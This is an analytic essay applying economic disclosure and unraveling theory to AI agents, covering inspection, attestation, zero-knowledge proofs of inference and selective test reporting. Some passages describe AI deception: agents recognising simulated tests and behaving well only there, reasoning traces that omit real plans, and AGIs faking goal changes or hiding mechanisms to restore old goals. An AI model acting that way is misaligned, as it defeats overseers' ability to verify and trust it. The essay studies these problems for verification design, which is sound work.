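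An agent that already qualifies for a standard contract gains nothing by proving more. Shishkin and colleagues work out how far weaker agents can exploit this. In one of their examples, a product's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the seller profits only if the buyer takes the full package, which she does if she expects a quality of at least 3/4. If sellers prove their exact quality, only the top quarter sell the full package. But a seller can instead prove only that his quality is at least 1/2. The average quality between 1/2 and 1 is 3/4, so the buyer still accepts, even though she understands what he is doing. Sellers above 3/4 have no reason to prove more, because they make the sale anyway, and those below 1/2 cannot truthfully make the claim.

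With three possible decisions, some agents can get more access than agents worth more to the company. Suppose an AI agent applies for access to a company's accounts. Using numbers from another of their examples, suppose the company grants supervised access if it expects the agent's worth to be at least 1/2 and full access if it expects at least 3/4, and that supervised access is worth half as much to the agent as full access. In the equilibrium that is best for agents, those worth between 5/16 and 11/16 get supervised access. Those worth more than 11/16 get full access, and so does a small group worth between 1/4 and 5/16, who prove only that their worth is either in that range or above 11/16. The company would refuse this small group if it could identify them, but they are too few to pull the combined average below 3/4.

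Full disclosure remains an equilibrium in these examples. It becomes the only one if the buyer can choose any quantity, because she then orders more whenever her opinion improves even slightly. A company could similarly restore the pressure on AI agents to disclose by raising their spending limits in small steps as they prove more, instead of only admitting or rejecting them.

### When good reports come from elsewhere

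So far the inspector has learned only from the agent. *Inside and outside information* (Quigley and Walther, 2017) studies a bank that can prove, at some cost, what its assets are worth before a regulator publishes stress test results. Investors will withdraw their money unless they expect the assets to be worth more than some minimum. Without a test, every bank above the minimum discloses. If the test is precise enough, the best banks expect an impressive result, so they stay silent and avoid the cost. Because the silent banks then include some excellent ones, a decent result is enough to reassure investors, and slightly weaker banks stop disclosing too. Quigley and Walther call this "reverse unraveling".

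Customer ratings could have the same effect among AI agents. Take the five equally common types from the earlier example, and an inspector that signs a contract if it expects a worth of at least 60. Proof costs an agent 20 percent of what the contract is worth to it. After the agent has decided whether to disclose, the inspector sees a rating:

| Worth | Excellent | Good | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
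| 100 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 75 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 50 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 0 or 25 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Suppose the inspector expects the 75s and 100s to disclose. It assumes that a silent agent with a good rating is a 50 and turns it down, but it signs with any agent rated excellent, so a 100 wins the contract 85 percent of the time without disclosing. Disclosing would raise its chance by only 15 percentage points, which isn't worth the cost, so the 100 stays silent. A 75 would win only 30 percent of the time by staying silent, so it still discloses.

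But a silent agent with a good rating could now be worth 100 or 50. Such agents are worth 71 on average, so the inspector signs with them. This raises the chance that a silent agent worth 75 gets a contract from 30 to 90 percent, so it stops disclosing too. Now no agent discloses, and an agent worth 50 gets a contract if it happens to get a good rating.

If the 100s got an excellent rating 79 percent of the time instead of 85, proof would be worth its cost to them, and disclosure by both types would be an equilibrium again. Quigley and Walther show that this is a general feature of their model, in which a small improvement in outside information can cause a large drop in what agents disclose.

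However, if even bad agents occasionally get top ratings, full disclosure by good agents always remains possible, because the inspector can attribute a silent agent's rating to luck. Farrell's test still favours the equilibrium with the least disclosure. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) finds that public information can instead increase voluntary disclosure, and Quigley and Walther find that small improvements in outside information tend to do the same if the inspector starts out optimistic.

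The assumption that disclosure has to come before the rating is doubtful for AI agents. Quigley and Walther defend it for banks because investors react quickly and audited evidence takes time to prepare. An AI agent that can export its logs in seconds could wait for its rating and disclose them if the rating was bad. Quigley and Walther acknowledge that the best types would have a stronger reason to disclose if they could wait. An agent that still refused after a bad rating could hardly claim to be relying on its reputation.

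Where the assumption does hold, silence may even serve a purpose. In the published version of the paper, *Inside and Outside Information* (2024), a regulator designing the test does best to aim for "public speech and private silence".

### Modesty as a sign of strength

Quigley and Walther's best banks stay quiet to save money. In the pass-mark model of Harbaugh and To, disclosure is free, but showing a certificate can make a good agent look worse. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the pass mark is 0.4, and the inspector has heard a rumour about the agent that is favourable with a probability equal to the agent's quality q. If no agent ever shows its certificate, the inspector expects a quality of 2/3 after a favourable rumour and 1/3 after an unfavourable one. On average, silence brings the agent

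q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1/3 = (1 + q)/3

If the inspector assumes that any agent showing its certificate has barely passed, an agent that shows one gets 0.4. An agent that has barely passed expects 0.47 if it stays silent, and better agents expect more, so none of them shows the certificate. The inspector's assumption is reasonable because the weakest agents that pass expect the least from rumours and so have the most to gain from showing a certificate. This equilibrium exists for any pass mark below 1/2.

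If the rumour separates strong agents from weak ones more sharply, there is also an equilibrium in which agents between 0.4 and 0.87 show the certificate, while those above 0.87 stay silent, as do the agents that failed. The strongest agents rely on the rumour to distinguish them from those that failed.

Harbaugh and To compare this with how economics professors use their titles. Of 128 professors at universities with doctoral programmes, 6 called themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in their voicemail greetings, compared with 33 of 121 at less prestigious universities. In course syllabi, the figures were 1 of 124 and 29 of 70.

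An AI agent that kept quiet about a common safety badge would lose this excuse if the test were harder or more finely graded. With a second pass mark at 0.6, an agent that just reaches it gains by showing the result, even if the inspector assumes the worst. In the only equilibrium, every agent shows the highest mark it has passed.

Bond and Zeng cite evidence that the best agents sometimes stay silent. Top business schools are the least likely to publish their rankings and middling ones the most likely, and the highest-rated restaurants tend not to display their hygiene grades. Bond and Zeng say this supports their theory, but it fits the other two explanations for this silence about as well. Two of the three explanations, reverse unraveling and modesty, only work if the inspector has another source of information. A selling agent that nobody has dealt with or heard of can't appeal to either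 when it refuses to open its logs.

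## Can an agent escape the pressure by being built so that it cannot be inspected?

An agent that keeps no logs cannot disclose any, and its developer may have intended this. The developer decides whether the agent records its deals, whether it writes out its reasoning, and whether a customer can run a copy of it. What an inspector should infer from an unreadable agent depends on what the developer knew when making those decisions, and on whether the inspector can see what was decided.

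### What an unreadable design reveals

A developer might choose the design before training, when it doesn't know which of the same five equally common types, worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, it will get. Being unreadable then reveals nothing about an agent's type, so an unreadable agent earns the average of 50. A readable agent earns its worth, which also averages 50. A developer that cares only about average income is therefore indifferent between the two designs, unless readability costs anything, in which case it will choose the unreadable one.

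Developers usually have some idea of how good their agents will be before they build them. A developer with a history of careful work expects to produce better agents than its rivals, so it has more to gain from a design that can be inspected. An inspector can therefore reasonably think less of a developer that chooses one that can't.

Suppose the developer trains the agent, learns its worth, and only then decides publicly whether to add logging. Leaving out the logging is then equivalent to staying silent, and the inspector can draw the same sceptical conclusion. But this inference holds only if the developer had a real choice. An inspector can't hold unreadable weights against one seller, because every large model has them. Keeping delivery records is easy by comparison, so their absence is more suspicious.

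Often the inspector can't see whether the developer chose to make the agent readable. If a selling agent claims to keep no logs and the buyer can't check, the buyer pays the blended price worked out earlier for agents whose ability to disclose is in doubt. But developers also have a reason to make their agents readable in secret. If every agent were unreadable and the inspector paid 50, a developer could secretly add logging, show the logs if the agent turned out to be worth 75 or 100, and otherwise claim to have none. The developer would then earn 65 on average, a gain of 15, so a market in which every agent is unreadable can't last unless logging costs more than that.

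### Choosing not to know

A developer faces the same temptation when deciding whether to test its own agent. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, find that a seller will avoid testing its product only if disclosure is mandatory, a result they call paradoxical.

Suppose agents are worth 50 on average, and a test costing 5 reveals an agent's exact worth. Without a duty to disclose, buyers can't pay 50 for untested agents, because a developer could test in secret, hide any bad result, and average 60 after paying for the test. Once buyers expect everyone to test, they assume a developer that reports no result is hiding a bad one, and they pay nothing for its agent. Every developer therefore tests and earns 45 on average. With a strictly enforced duty to disclose, buyers can believe that a developer reporting no result hasn't tested. Untested agents then sell for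 50, so nobody tests.

The tests in this example only move money between developers, so the 5 that each one spends is wasted. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes such "mere foreknowledge" from information that can raise value, such as knowledge of a fault that the developer can repair. He finds that voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to investigate, and that it is desirable to require sellers to disclose. Buyers may need to be free to keep silent, because otherwise they would have too little reason to look for useful information.

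Shavell's case for requiring sellers to disclose depends on what the sellers know at the start. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that the duty gives the ideal outcome if both sides begin equally informed, but not if the seller already knows more, as an AI developer usually would. *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure* identifies a setting in which a party without enough bargaining power investigates too little, even when disclosure is voluntary.

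Safety tests are useful to customers, who can avoid a danger once they know about it. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) first consider firms that are not liable for the harm their products cause. If the amount these firms know is fixed, consumers are better off when firms must disclose it. But firms learn more about their products' risks when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about unfavourable findings, so society can be better off without mandatory disclosure.

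Penalties for nondisclosure don't remove the problem. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) finds that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from looking for information, so the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) studies a seller who owes damages if he withholds an estimate he had before the sale, but owes nothing if he never made one. Higher damages, or a higher chance of getting caught, make him disclose less often, probably because buyers pay more for an asset sold without disclosure if they expect compensation later.

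These results suggest that a law requiring AI developers to publish every dangerous finding could lead them to run fewer tests, unless it also required them to run the tests. The results also help an inspector judge a developer's claim that it never checked its agent for some fault. The claim is fairly believable if the test is expensive or the developer would face a heavy penalty for hiding a result. If the test is cheap and nobody enforces disclosure, the inspector should suspect that the developer ran it and is hiding a bad result.

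### Choosing the test

A developer that does test its agent can still choose how to test it. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) model a seller who doesn't know the quality of its asset and privately chooses a test, which may produce a provable result or none. They compare the seller to a doctoral student who submits a paper to a journal before looking for a job. She tells employers if the journal invites a revision, but if it rejects the paper she can keep quiet, and employers won't know whether she failed, is still waiting or never submitted.

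Suppose a developer can choose between two tests of its agent. One produces a provable result 75 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, regardless of the agent's worth. The table shows what a silent agent would be worth on average, depending on which results the developer hides:

| Results hidden | Test that works 75% of the time | Test that works 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3 | 41.7 |
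| 0 and 25 | 29.5 | 39.3 |
| 0, 25 and 50 | 33.9 | 40.6 |

DeMarzo and colleagues prove a *minimum principle*: in equilibrium the seller chooses the test and disclosure rule that make the payment for silence as low as possible. In this example, that payment is 29.5. If the inspector expected the less reliable test and paid 39.3 for silence, a developer could secretly switch to the more reliable one and earn 55.4 on average. The inspector must therefore expect the more reliable test. The developer then earns 50 on average, the same as if nobody could test, but would get only 29.5 if it skipped the test.

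The pressure disappears if the inspector can see which test the developer chose, even when the developer reports no result. Every test then brings in 50 on average, the same as no test, so a developer would rather save the expense of testing. Staying ignorant therefore loses a developer money only if it can't prove that it ran no test.

The developer also has no reason to prove more than it needs to distinguish its agent from the silent ones. If a certificate shows only that an agent is worth at least 50, every agent that holds it earns 75, whether it is worth 50 or 100, and silent agents still earn 29.5. DeMarzo and colleagues therefore expect simple pass/fail certificates to dominate if they are cheaper or more reliable than detailed tests. They also find that sellers set the pass mark too low. In the example, raising it to 75 would reduce the average squared gap between payment and worth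 from 739 to 647. A seller with private reasons for confidence will choose a harder test to set itself apart, so inspectors have some reason for doubt when an AI developer chooses an easy safety test over an available harder one.

Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, models a sender that secretly chooses what to learn about a fact that is either good or bad, and then reports to a receiver. If the sender can prove news that is better than the receiver's starting belief, then in every equilibrium it reveals everything it has learned, and it influences the receiver only through what it chose not to learn.

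Suppose half of all selling agents are reliable, as in the opening case, and the buyer signs only if it is at least 80 percent sure that an agent is reliable. With a perfectly accurate test, 100 out of 200 agents win a contract. Developers would win more contracts overall with a less accurate test that passes every reliable agent and one in four unreliable ones. Then 125 agents pass, 80 percent of them are reliable, and the buyer signs with all 125. The developers have hidden no results, because they never found out which 25 of those agents were unreliable.

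The remedy in Escudé's model is to make good news credible only when it is conclusive. A pass on the blunt test would then not be credible, so the developers would choose the accurate test and disclose its result. An inspector that can decide which evidence to accept might do something similar by ignoring any test that unreliable agents sometimes pass, though few real tests of AI agents could exclude every unreliable agent.

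### Refusing every request

Instead of building an unreadable agent, a developer could announce that its agents refuse all inspections. If it announces this before it knows how good the agents are, and every agent keeps to the policy, the inspector in the five-type example still pays 50.

The agent worth 100 could earn 100 by opening its logs, so it gains 50 every time it makes an exception to this policy. The agent worth 75 would gain 25. Once an inspector suspects such exceptions, it pays less for a refusal, and unraveling begins. A private exception, made for one important customer under a confidentiality agreement, is especially tempting because other customers may never hear of it.

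A firm that sells many agents has less to gain from opening them to inspection. With one agent of each type, it earns 250 under the policy. If it opens its two best agents to inspection, it earns 325 until customers notice. Customers then pay only 25 for each of the other three, so the firm's earnings return to 250. If inspections cost anything, the firm ends up worse off, so customers have some reason to believe that it will keep its policy. But a firm whose agents are all better than its rivals' would gain permanently by opening them, and unraveling could then begin among firms.

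Sometimes the policy is valuable in itself. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if it isn't sure which it faces. If the attacker knows the AGI can't lie, the AGI will announce when the castle is strong, so its silence reveals a weak one. If the attacker knows the AGI can lie, it won't believe anything the AGI says and will always raid the fields.

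Suppose the loss is 10 from a raid and 100 from destruction. The AGI then loses 50 on average if it can't lie and 10 if it can. A binding rule never to provide proof would have the same benefit as being able to lie, but only if the AGI adopts it before learning the castle's strength. Once it knows that the castle is strong, it could avoid the loss of 10 by providing proof. The rule also works only if the attacker believes that the AGI can't break it, and an AI agent might have to open at least part of its code to inspection to prove that it can't.

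### Whether competition favours readable goals

Miller and colleagues still think that an AGI would often want others to see its goals. In one example, an AGI promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Alice foresees that it will have no reason to give the reward once she has done so, and she treats it badly. She could trust the promise if the AGI visibly changed its goals so that breaking its word would be bad by its own standards. This requires its goals to be at least partly observable.

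Unraveling also applies to design, because others who know that an AGI could make itself honest in this way will be suspicious if it does not. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell, recognised by everyone, that forces its user to tell the truth. Anyone who declined to cast it before a trial or a business negotiation would seem less trustworthy than if the spell did not exist. They suggest that an AGI might even rewrite its code to make its goals easier to read, and that its actions would reveal some of them anyway.

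A good reputation may not replace inspection. Miller and colleagues argue that an AGI that can rewrite its goals loses less by breaking a promise, because it can regain trust through another rewrite. Others will therefore put less weight on its past behaviour.

They expect the pressure to be greatest when many AGIs with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive, a slight disadvantage is fatal, and the AGIs don't coordinate to limit the competition. Under these conditions an AGI might give up almost all its original goals for ones that make others treat it well. An AGI far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to do this. Even a weaker AGI would rather fake the change, or hide a mechanism that later restores its old goals, so others would demand evidence that is hard to fake.

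The argument is informal and rests on stories and small games. It also assumes partial observability from the start, which is part of what it would need to show. It gives a reason for an AGI to become more readable than it already is, but doesn't show that an AGI with completely opaque goals could start the process.

### Why opaque designs may last

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests why AGIs that can't inspect each other might stay that way even if they could design more transparent successors. Designing them may be difficult and slow, and an AGI that spends time on it could fall critically behind its rivals. Clifton thinks this is most plausible early in a period when several AGIs are gaining power at once. Some AGIs might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can redesign themselves or examine an opponent. The post is part of a series, *When does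 technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), which includes a scenario where the world gets locked into architectures that can't solve such information and commitment problems.

The four conditions for extreme competition leave out how long a redesign takes. Suppose an unreadable agent worth 50 earns only 25 a month, because most better agents have already become readable. A readable version would earn 50, but rebuilding takes four months with no income. The agent forgoes 100 during the rebuild and needs another four months to recover it. If a rival can permanently take its customers in the meantime, the agent may never recover that income. Competition can therefore make readability valuable but too risky to pursue.

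Opacity may also persist because it is common. If every agent is unreadable, the inspector pays 50 for each, so only the agents worth 75 and 100 could gain by rebuilding first. Even they won't do it if rebuilding costs more than they would gain.

Waiting to become readable also has risks. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers whether agents could "lock out" some schemes for making conflict less harmful by committing to them too late. Clifton notes that one version of these schemes relies on strong powers of disclosure, so an agent that becomes readable only after others have committed may be too late to use it.

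Redesign may not be enough to make very complex systems inspectable. Clifton suggests that the only way to learn how willing such a system is to fight may be to run resource-intensive simulations of what it would do in many situations, and that it may be hard to verify that the information the system provides is real. An inspector that knew of this limit could not treat it as evidence against any particular system.

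## Can an AI agent prove what it is?

Unraveling requires evidence that cannot be false. An AI agent can hand over its own code, or a copy of itself to test, but it usually has nobody to confirm that either is genuine.

Clifton suggests that AGIs could avoid some conflicts by letting their counterparts inspect copies of them until it is clear what commitments they have made. A reader of the post asked how an inspector would know that it had received a true copy. One of its authors agreed that this mattered and that ignoring it can make the case for optimism look too strong. The author knew of no paper on programs that read each other's code that explains how a program could get enough evidence that the code is real. The post had assumed that AGIs might solve the problem in ways people can't foresee, but the author accepted that they might also find unforeseeable ways to deceive each other.

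Suppose the selling agent from the opening case gives the buyer a copy of itself to test. If an unreliable seller can pass off a reliable program as its own, reliable and unreliable sellers will hand over the same program. The buyer then learns no more from the test than from the claim "we always deliver on time". The buyer also has no reason to think worse of a seller that refuses, so unraveling never starts.

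The buyer needs to establish the agent's *identity*, meaning that the program the buyer examined is the one that will act. The buyer also needs to know the agent's *disposition*, meaning whether that program will keep the deal. Most of the available hardware and cryptography helps only with identity.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected region, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's operating system can't tamper with. They can also sign a statement of which program is running there, which is known as *remote attestation*. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure:

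1. As the program loads, the processor computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The program receives an input, produces an output and requests an attestation.
3. The processor signs a document containing the program's fingerprint and a fingerprint of the input and output. The signing key traces back to the chip maker or the cloud provider.
4. The inspector checks the signature, compares the program's fingerprint with one it has computed from the published code, and checks that the other fingerprint matches the messages it sent and received.

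This partly solves the true-copy problem. A buyer that has tested a program can record its fingerprint and ask for an attestation with every message in the negotiation. If the fingerprints match, the tested program produced the messages. But the seller may have other programs, and one of them might decide next week whether to ship the parts. The buyer would need an attestation for that decision as well.

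Jin and colleagues used the method to prove that an AI agent's replies had passed through a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's messages and actions. Verification caught all 210 simulated attacks in which a developer changed the guardrail's code, the attestation or the reply. Running inside the protected region made the agent's replies and the guardrail 25 to 38 percent slower. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one.

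The attestation left a lot unproved. The developer's private agent loaded after the processor had taken the fingerprint, so the attestation didn't identify it. The language model ran on another company's servers, and customers had to decide for themselves whether to trust that company. In one experiment the guardrail caught 54 percent of unsafe cases, and 41 percent of its alarms were false. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

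A developer can also put the model itself in the protected region. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this adds less than 7 percent to the running time of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on NVIDIA's hardware, and almost nothing to that of a 70-billion-parameter one. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses such hardware to run a safety benchmark and tie the result to the model that customers later use. Its prototype was slow and expensive because it ran without a graphics processor. A production version would probably have about a fivefold overhead.

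Few customers can get such evidence yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) classes attested inference as "near-term". It finds that Google and Amazon sell the secure machines but don't offer attestation through their main services for running AI models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such service. Anthropic has announced research on the subject in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, but says the purpose is to protect model weights and users' data. The same hardware could also limit what information an inspector takes away from an inspection.

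Anyone who relies on attestation has to trust the chip vendor. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that attestation depends on the vendor's keys and firmware, and works only on certain chips. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the inspector's list of approved programs must be up to date.

### Mathematical proof that a model wrote a reply

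A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a statement is true without learning anything else. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a fingerprint of the model's weights that it can't later match to different weights. After answering a prompt, the provider computes a proof that the model with those weights produces that reply to that prompt. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply, without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

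Until recently such proofs were far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a model with 7 billion parameters. Another system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

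In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves about 110 tokens a second from the same model on a single graphics processor. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its main measurements. In the same month, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presented a system for smaller models whose weights are public. The two ran on different hardware, so the speeds are only roughly comparable:

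| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one graphics processor | 110 tokens a second | 44 tokens a second |
| Cost compared with ordinary inference | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
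| Time to check on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents at public prices, which is negligible for a contract worth $200. But each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model completely.

In both systems, the proof covers a modified version of the model. Ordinary inference uses rounded decimals, and the result can vary slightly with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. FlashProve and Sable avoid this by doing all the arithmetic in whole numbers. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time, and scores 81.8 percent instead of 83.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

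Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. A seller that wants to use such exact proofs therefore has to run the whole-number model in its actual business.

The proofs also differ in how much of a reply they check. By default, FlashProve checks a single token per request. It can check every token, but by a looser standard, and a truncated reply still passes. Sable checks the whole reply, including any random choices and where the model stopped.

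Song, an independent researcher, proposes spot checks that work with ordinary decimal arithmetic. With the default settings, they guarantee detection only if at least half of the computation, or half of the tokens, breaks the rules. Lowering that threshold to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work.

Suppose the buyer holds a flawless proof that the seller's model wrote "the parts will arrive on Friday". The promise is still cheap talk. The proof doesn't even show that the parts exist, because the model may have read a wrong figure in the stock database. Song explicitly says that the proofs don't cover the truth of such outside information.

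### Evidence that the agent will keep the deal

Proof of identity becomes more valuable when many people have studied the same program. If a thousand buyers have tested a model with particular instructions, a seller that proves it runs the same model and instructions can rely on all their results. Song's commitment therefore includes any hidden instructions along with the weights.

A buyer could tell apart the two kinds of seller in the opening case, which keep 95 and 60 percent of their promises, by simulating just 20 contracts with a verified copy of the agent. If the buyer requires the copy to keep at least 17, 98 percent of reliable agents pass and fewer than 2 percent of unreliable ones do. Ruling out rare failures takes many more simulations. To be 95 percent confident that an agent breaks fewer than one contract in a thousand, the buyer would need about 3,000 simulated contracts without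 a breach.

These figures hold only if the copy doesn't recognise the simulation. This is doubtful, because some recent language models have written in their reasoning that a situation looked like a test. Suppose half of the unreliable agents recognise the simulation and keep every contract in it. About 51 percent of unreliable agents then pass, and the probability that an agent that passes is reliable falls from 98 to 66 percent. Simulating 1,000 contracts instead of 20 would raise this to just 67 percent, because the extra contracts only help to detect agents that don't recognise the test. A failed test is still informative, since about 97 percent of the agents that fail are unreliable.

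Reasoning traces have a similar weakness. A proof of inference could confirm that the committed model wrote a trace before it replied, and that nobody substituted a more flattering one afterwards. The trace could still omit the real reasons for the decision. Suppose half of all sellers plan to abandon the contract if they get a better offer, and this plan appears in 60 percent of those sellers' traces. A buyer that finds no such plan in a seller's trace can be 71 percent sure that the seller means to stay. If newer models reason less explicitly and the plan appears in 20 percent of those traces, the buyer can be only 56 percent sure.

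Opening its weights isn't enough for an agent to prove what it is, either. Leskelä argues in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that someone who can interpret an agent's decisions can't necessarily verify what it will do in a particular negotiation. She compares this to biology, where researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* but, after years of work, still can't fully explain its behaviour. An agent could also arrange something in its surroundings before an inspection, and the weights would show no sign of it.

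Leskelä considers having a much more powerful system judge whether agents mean what they promise. Several agents could build it together, so that none could secretly bias it. Even this arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on an agent's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour, and running it might take more resources than the agents gain from trusting each other. A chain of trust is a less resource-intensive possibility. If one agent can verify a second because they share components, and the second can verify a third because they have a long history together, the second can vouch for the others.

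*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, another version of Leskelä's essay, describes how an agent can avoid the problem by handing a commitment to an automatic mechanism so simple that outsiders can see how it will behave. Its example is a Soviet nuclear control system that sensors alone could presumably trigger.

A selling agent could do something similar with the $1,000 bond from the earlier example. It would deposit the money with a twenty-line program that pays the buyer unless the carrier confirms delivery by Friday. Attestation would prove that this program controls the money, and anyone who can read code could see what it will do. For a program this small, proving identity also proves disposition. The buyer would still know little about the seller, but would need to know less because of the bond.

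### Showing only the good results

An agent or its developer can choose which test results to show, even if every result is genuine. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender that commits to one public test and may then be able to run more tests in private and disclose only some of the results. The receiver doesn't know how many extra tests the sender could have run.

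Suppose a company gives an AI agent supervised access to its accounts if it is at least one-third sure that the agent is reliable, and full access if it is at least two-thirds sure. Supervised access is worth 2 to the agent's developer and full access is worth 3. Of 200 agents, 50 are reliable. The developers commit to a public test that all 50 reliable agents pass, along with 100 of the 150 unreliable ones. One in three agents that pass is reliable, so the company gives them all supervised access, and developers earn an average of 1.5 per agent across all 200.

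Now suppose half of the developers can also run a perfectly accurate test in private, and the company can't tell which ones. Of the 50 reliable agents, 25 take this test, and their developers show the results and get full access. That leaves 25 reliable and 100 unreliable agents that passed the public test but whose developers show no private result. Only one in five is reliable, so the company turns them all away. Developers that couldn't run the private test lose their access because the company can't tell them apart from developers hiding a bad result.

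The developers can repair some of the damage by committing to a stricter public test, but by Dai and colleagues' formula, they can then earn at most 1.31 per agent. They would earn more if they could all give up the ability to run private tests.

The problem disappears if the company knows how many extra tests each developer can run. If the number is five, a developer can run five meaningless tests and show all five results to prove it is hiding nothing. This number is especially hard to know for AI agents because a developer can copy an agent and test it thousands of times overnight. Attestation can show that a result came from a certain model, but not how many other results exist. To show that, the developer might have to keep the model on a machine where a third party counts every run.

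Requiring developers to register tests in advance would help only if someone enforced the rule. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors were legally required to report results. Only 41 percent of the trials met the one-year deadline.

If the company offered only one level of access, an agent that had already earned it could also stop disclosing information without arousing suspicion. This complicates the earlier suggestion to encourage disclosure by raising an agent's spending limits in small steps. Each step would also give developers a reason to run more tests in private and show only the best results.

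### Where unraveling could begin

With the tools of late 2026, a seller can prove which small program controls a payment and which guardrail screened a message. It can also prove which model wrote the message, if it runs a suitable version of that model, and it can tie a test score to the model that took the test. But it can't prove that a large model will act as promised.

Unraveling could therefore begin with the model's identity. If buyers pay more for agents that run on a well-tested model, they would eventually assume that a silent seller uses the cheapest model available. The price of the proofs wouldn't prevent this. In Jovanovic's disclosure model, a proof costing 6.4 cents would leave fewer than one agent in a thousand silent if agents' worth were spread evenly between zero and $200.

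A bigger obstacle is that many sellers rent a closed model from a provider that offers no proofs, so buyers can't blame them for having none. If this were true of half the sellers in a market, and buyers couldn't tell which half, silent sellers would get 41 percent of the top price by the earlier calculation with unable agents. That is less than the average of 50 percent, but enough for many weaker sellers to stay silent. Those weaker sellers would lose this excuse if the large providers began to offer proofs to everyone who rents their models.

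Proving which model a seller runs would still not distinguish two sellers that give the same model different instructions, or one that ships on time from one that doesn't. For that, the buyer needs the delivery records. A seller could keep its log inside an attested program so that nobody can edit it, but still send its riskier orders through a second agent with a separate log. To detect this, the buyer would have to know the total number of orders, just as the company above has to know the number of tests. A marketplace that processes every payment already has that number. If it published the total for each seller, buyers could see when delivery records were missing, and sellers with good records would have a reason to show them in full.

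## What if opening up reveals more than the other side needs to know?

A seller that opens its delivery records to prove its reliability may also reveal who its customers are, what they paid, and how far it cut prices when business was slow. The buyer only needs to know about reliability, but it can use the rest in the next negotiation. The disclosure costs considered so far were mostly fixed amounts or shares of an agent's worth. Here the cost depends on what the inspector does with the information, so the inspector could remove it by binding itself not to exploit the extra information.

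### Two countries and a weak point

DiGiovanni and Clifton study this problem using an example of two countries disputing a territory. They adapt the example from a 2011 article by Slantchev and Tarar and work it out in symbols, but it is easier to follow with numbers.

The agent is a country that knows whether its army is strong or weak. In a war it wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. The winner takes the territory, which is worth 1, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The inspector is the rival country, which believes that the agent is strong with probability 0.4. The inspector makes a *take-it-or-leave-it offer* of a share of the territory, and the two countries go to war if the agent refuses.

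A strong agent expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, and a weak one expects 0.2. If the inspector offers 0.6, both types accept and it keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, a weak agent accepts and the inspector keeps 0.8, but a strong agent fights and the inspector can expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. On average, the low offer brings it

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

The inspector therefore offers 0.2 and accepts a 40 percent chance of war. It would make this offer, by DiGiovanni and Clifton's formula, whenever it thought the chance of a strong army was below two thirds. A war destroys 0.2, so the two countries together lose 0.08 on average.

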